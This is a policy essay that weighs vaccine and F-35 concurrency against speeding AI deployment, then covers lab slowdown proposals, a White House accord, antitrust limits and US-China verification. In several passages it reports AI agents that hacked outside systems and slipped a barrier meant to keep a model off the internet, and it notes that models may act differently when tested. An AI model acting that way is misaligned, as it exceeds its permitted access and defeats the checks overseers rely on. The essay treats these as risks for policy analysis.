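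With invented figures of a 50% chance of success, $1 billion of production and four months saved, manufacturing a vaccine before its trials finish pays off if each month saved is worth more than $250 million. A month was worth far more than that in a pandemic that was killing thousands of Americans a week. The calculation leaves out harm to patients because nobody outside a trial receives the vaccine until it has passed.

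Two of the vaccines the government backed, AstraZeneca's and the one from Sanofi and GSK, never received American authorisation, and a third, Novavax's, received it only in July 2022. The original deals for these three were worth up to $4.9 billion. Companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the programme's own target.

The US Covid-19 vaccine programme also relaxed some safeguards. For emergency use, the FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up on half of the participants, whereas full approval normally requires six months. Federal law also protected the manufacturers from most injury lawsuits, which weakened one of their reasons for caution.

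Other checks had to find risks that trials missed. In April 2021 officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a rare, dangerous type of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people would have only a 2% chance of including a single case, so monitoring after release was the only practical way to detect the problem.

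The two-month rule made authorisation before the November presidential election practically impossible. The White House objected, but the FDA published the rule anyway. Nine competing vaccine companies had already jointly promised not to seek approval without results from a large trial.

Russia instead licensed its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before a large trial, after testing it on 76 people. Production still took time, so large-scale vaccination began only in early December, nine days before the United States, and skipping the large trial had gained very little. The vaccine later performed well in such a trial, so the risk did not lead to a medical disaster, but surveys found that most Russians were unwilling to take it. The hasty approval was probably only one reason for their distrust.

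### The F-35

Concurrency means producing a weapon while still developing and testing it. The Air Force built its first ICBMs this way in the 1950s, when time seemed short, and the Pentagon later used the method on a much larger scale for the F-35. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* describes the Pentagon's 2006 plan to buy 424 aircraft for more than $49 billion by 2013, the year it expected to finish initial operational testing.

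The F-35 programme finished its initial operational testing in 2023. The Pentagon had slowed its purchases before then, but in 2022 it was still buying up to 152 aircraft a year. Defense One (2022) quoted GAO's warning that each aircraft built before testing ended could add to the cost of later repairs.

The F-35 programme complied with the law on operational tests and did not enter full-rate production until March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft as "low-rate" production. A legally required test can therefore be much less effective if officials are allowed to buy almost everything they want before it ends.

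The Pentagon accepted this partly because its existing fighters were ageing and a busy production line lowers the price of each aircraft. Planners also trusted computer modelling to catch most faults before flight tests. In GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), officials defended postponing some critical repairs until after the full-rate decision, saying it was reasonable to fix them during production. The military also got useful aircraft sooner. The Marines flew the F-35 in combat in 2018, five years before operational testing ended.

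Direct repairs were not ruinous. In 2013 the Pentagon expected to spend about $1.7 billion on correcting early aircraft, a small fraction of what it was paying for them. Other costs were harder to contain:

- **Early aircraft that fell behind.** The watchdog group POGO reported in 2017 that the Air Force might leave 108 early jets, worth about $21 billion, without the upgrades they needed for full combat use. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".
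- **Longer testing.** In GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017), auditors warned that delays, partly due to software problems, could add more than $1 billion to the cost of development.
- **Undelivered aircraft.** By April 2024 new jets were going straight into storage because a package of computer hardware and software was not ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the delay to concurrency. Deliveries resumed in July, but an American general warned that the problems were not over, as reported by Losey (2024), in *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*.
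- **Late upgrades.** By September 2025 the modernisation programme called Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

Some of the F-35's problems have causes other than concurrency. The share of time an F-35 could perform all its missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in 2025, and GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) points to a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors. Separating the causes may become harder, because in September 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of the annual audit of F-35 production for the first time in two decades, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026).

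### Removing delay and removing a check

Both programmes paid for production before testing had ended, and both could be described as "cutting red tape". They differed in what the government could do after a failed test. If Pfizer's vaccine had failed, the FDA would have refused it and the doses would never have reached patients. If an F-35 test revealed a serious fault, the Pentagon had to repair aircraft it already owned, restrict their use or accept the fault.

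A government can cut delay without removing a safeguard if it still learns the same things as before and can act on them before anyone gets hurt. Cancelling a test removes a safeguard, and so does committing so early that the result can't change the decision.

| Shortcut | Time saved | Could a bad result still prevent use? |
|---|---|---|
| Making vaccine doses during trials | Months of production | Yes, at the cost of wasted doses |
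| Two months of vaccine follow-up instead of six | About four months | Only for harms that appear early |
| Building F-35s during testing | Years of waiting for aircraft | Rarely, because the military already had them |
| Deploying an AI model within 30 days of its release | Depends on the usual wait | Only if officials are willing to miss the deadline |

For each waiver, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board would do well to ask the question in the table's last column. Accepting another office's security approval saves time without losing information if the two offices use the model in similar ways. But if the Pentagon drops a test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, it may not find out until an attack.

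Who approves the product also matters. The departments that bought the vaccines wanted them quickly, but the FDA judged whether they worked, and it had little to gain from approving a bad one. An official who has spent $1 billion on a product and promised it by a certain date will find it much harder to reject.

Funding like Warp Speed's would do less to speed up AI. Warp Speed paid companies to build factories and run trials that they might otherwise have postponed, whereas frontier labs already have private money and finished products. Most of the delay in putting models to use is inside government. An agency could shorten it by preparing secure computers, training its staff and writing its tests before a model comes out. It could also copy Pfizer's contract by paying only if the model passes.

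### How far the comparison holds for AI

Concurrency should be cheaper for software than for aircraft. A mechanic has to take each F-35 out of service to repair it, whereas a lab can replace a model for millions of online customers in hours. An agency can also learn from limited early use. If a chatbot only drafts routine letters, its mistakes are easy to see, and staff check every letter, waiting for perfect tests would waste time.

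The F-35's troubles show the limits of this argument, since much of the recent delay came from software. An update to a military system has to work with the systems around it. On classified networks, a model stays unchanged until the Pentagon tests and installs a new version, and nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Each update can also introduce new faults. Pfizer's trial remained informative because the company kept making the same vaccine, but a test of one AI model may reveal little about its successor.

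Quick repairs help only after someone has noticed the fault. Vaccine researchers could compare infections in the vaccinated and placebo groups, but a commander who follows a model's bad advice may never find out what better advice would have achieved. A vaccine also works the same way inside and outside a trial, while a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use.

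AI testers can repeat a test far more easily than vaccine researchers can, which is a large advantage. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, a trial that vaccinates 22,000 people has about an 80% chance of missing it. A tester who runs a model a million times has less than a 0.01% chance of missing an equally common fault. But this is true only if the tests resemble real use closely enough to trigger the fault, so a tester can't learn how a model handles forged radar data by asking it a million easy questions.

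Identical copies make the remaining faults more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 offices use separate systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. About ten will fail each year, and the other 990 can help them. If all 1,000 use one model with a 1% annual chance of a fault that affects every copy, most years will have no failures, but about once a century every office will fail at once. The average number of failures per year is the same, but a plan for coping with ten will not work for 1,000.

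In the 1960s American weapons designers discovered that a safety device in the warhead of early Polaris missiles could prevent the warhead from exploding when it was meant to. A large share of the stockpile had the defect, so many of the weapons might not have worked, even though the submarines carrying them were well protected against a Soviet attack.

A staged release reduces this danger for AI. An agency can start with a few offices, keep another supplier's model running for comparison, and expand only if the results are good. This works well when the same kinds of problem come up every week. It protects much less against a fault that appears only in wartime, because a peacetime trial could run for years without triggering it. For wartime uses, testers have to simulate those conditions before deployment, because otherwise the first real test will involve every copy at once.

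## Whether rivals can slow down together

Competitors could slow down together under a common rule, though supporters of racing often treat slowing down alone as the only alternative. Congress could impose such a rule on American labs, and several of those labs' leaders say they would welcome a slower pace. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents.

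### What the labs say they want

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

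Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one ever became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea and agreed that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also broke into the company Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

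In a prisoner's dilemma, each competitor does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. The labs have a better chance of slowing down together if they race only because they expect their rivals to, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a lab gives up nothing by promising to slow down if everyone else does, so the letter is only weak evidence of what the labs would do.

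### An accord without a speed limit

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

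1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
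4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The outside auditor is the most valuable addition, because a company's own staff may hesitate to report that a launch should wait. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the other practices, and that these don't always work. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a barrier meant to keep it off the internet.

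The accord contains no penalties, and a company could follow all four of its layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee could have helped only if someone had told it about those warnings.

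### A wait before the next model

Two weeks earlier, Amodei (2026) had asked for more than this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if the labs used it for alignment research.

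He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, as some bank supervisors do inside banks, with access like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The law would let the government block risky training. The speed limit would require a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

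The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research. While it waits, the lab can keep working at its old speed. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

**W × (1 − 1 ÷ s)**

| How much faster research would be | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 12 days | 18 days |
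| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore be a light burden while AI helps researchers only modestly, and heaviest when AI improves itself quickly. That is a sensible design, because safety research is most likely to fall behind during rapid self-improvement.

It would also use up a national lead if China did not follow the same rule. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. That lead would last for five to seven generations of models if each new model doubled the speed of research, but only three or four if each made research ten times as fast. An American law could start without China, but before long it would need either Chinese cooperation or continued limits on China's chips.

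Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a lab thinks it can wait when its rivals have to wait too. Gan estimates that a common rule delaying AI by at most a year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which suggests the extra restraint could greatly reduce the risk if his assumptions hold.

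### Regulatory capture and other interests

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to serve itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. The September proposal had been better received. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) recalls that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it, while Huang had publicly opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

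Sacks has reasonable grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Its planned stock market listing could value it at more than $2 trillion. A rule that keeps every company in its current position may benefit the leader. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and such a crackdown would hurt the labs that sell cheaper models.

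The opponents have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to compete and would like to sell more of them in China. Sacks made his career as a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups usually prefer light regulation. Neither side's interests show that it is insincere, and they have no bearing on whether a 60-day wait would prevent an accident.

The law's details would be better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's motives. If the wait applied only to models more capable than any now in use, it would slow the leading lab and let others catch up. If it applied whenever a lab greatly improved on its own previous model, it would also slow the labs that were behind, and so protect the leader. Congress could reduce this risk by choosing the first version and leaving the decisions to evaluators whom the labs neither hire nor pay.

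### Why the labs can't simply agree

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If five carmakers agreed to delay their new models by three months, customers would lose the benefits of competition, and a court would be unlikely to accept good intentions as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to protect public safety.

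Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's first essay. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the subscribers allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. The suit could still discourage the labs from discussing how a slowdown would work.

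Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both positions are defensible because the legal risk depends on what the labs discuss. Sharing a method for detecting a dangerous model is fairly safe, but agreeing on a release date, which is closer to what a real slowdown would require, is much riskier. The White House accord mostly avoids the problem because it covers audits and controls. Trump's signature on it would not protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on how fast to move.

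A lab that waits 60 days because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone, and the law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a statute. Elected officials set the length of the wait and can change it, whereas a private agreement would leave that choice to companies that profit from it.

One intermediate option is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. It also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Another option is guidance from regulators. Most of the experts who responded in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) welcomed guidance but opposed a formal exemption for AI companies. Guidance would probably be enough for talks about safety methods, but the labs would need government backing to agree on a limit on how fast they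 develop AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, that was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks lapsed with the change of government in Washington. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the two countries agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks.

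During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or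 what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Such an agreement would go further than the September statements, so the report deserves caution until an official text confirms the agreement and defines the guardrails. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes.

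The race-to-deploy argument has limited these talks. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is a reason to oppose limits on the United States alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose limits that would slow China equally.

A hotline for AI incidents can still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab and shut down an American hospital network, a quick call could stop Washington from mistaking the accident for an attack. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that earlier military talks between the two countries lasted when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow, and both sides saw some value in them. Talks about a hotline would keep to a narrow subject much more easily than talks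 about limiting the speed of AI development.

A limit would need only a few members to be useful. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a United Nations panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that computing power. But both countries are building rival groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, while 34 joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI.

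### The Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

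The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because it includes the United States, China and the European Union, but it works by consensus and cannot punish a member that breaks a commitment. The proposed compact has no announced limit on speed, so its most likely benefit is to make inspections and incident reports normal before anyone needs them to enforce a stricter rule.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Britain could require independent checks at home without waiting for the G20, and would then have a working example to offer the other members.

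### What inspectors could see

A country will not slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rival has done the same. Some limits are much easier to check than others.

| What an agreement limits | How inspectors could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chip sales, electricity use, visits to data centres | Smuggled chips, secret military sites |
| Large training runs | Computing logs, records kept by the chips | Splitting a run between sites, disguising it as work for customers |
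| Using AI to build better AI | Evaluators inside labs | A hidden project that evaluators never visit |
| Better training methods | Almost nothing from outside | Private research by a small team |

Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 of the Nvidia chips that labs used in 2024 draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can find the building, and electricity records can show how heavily it is being used. Neither can show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need computing logs and some way to confirm that nobody has altered them.

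Better training methods weaken any limit on computing power over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 12,500 in two years. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and inspectors would have to watch more sites, including smaller ones.

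Inspection is much easier inside one country than between rivals. An American regulator could demand records, question employees and put evaluators in every lab. Few governments would let a foreign rival do that, especially where the same computers serve the armed forces. Foreign inspectors could also learn secrets that help their own country's labs. Current methods could therefore check compliance with a rule for American companies, but not with a treaty that also covered secret military research.

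China would have particular reason to demand strict inspections. If the United States hid a tenth of its share of the largest AI supercomputers, the hidden part would equal about half of China's share.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what a country gains if it cheats and nobody notices, P what it loses if the other side catches it, and d the chance of that happening. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

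**d > G ÷ (G + P)**

If a rival would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose by being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need a better than 90% chance. An agreement therefore becomes harder to enforce as the prize for winning grows. Governments can help by increasing that loss, for example by agreeing in advance to cut off a cheat's access to chips.

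How quickly inspectors detect cheating matters as much as whether they detect it. Suppose both countries agree to halve their pace when the United States is seven months ahead, but China secretly continues at full speed. China would gain half a month on the United States for every month it cheated, so it would need 14 months to catch up. If inspectors detected the cheating after four months, the United States would still be five months ahead and could return to full speed.

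A lead makes it safer for the United States to try an agreement, because it could lose some ground to Chinese cheating without falling behind. Supporters of racing usually use the lead to argue the opposite. China lacks this protection, because American cheating would put it further behind.

If AI accelerates research, the lead leaves much less time to detect cheating. If both countries' research became ten times as fast and they still agreed to halve their pace, a country that cheated would gain five months of today's progress on the other every month. The seven-month lead would then last about six weeks. Inspectors who need four months to detect cheating would be fast enough today but too slow by then, so governments would have to build a faster system before research accelerates that much.
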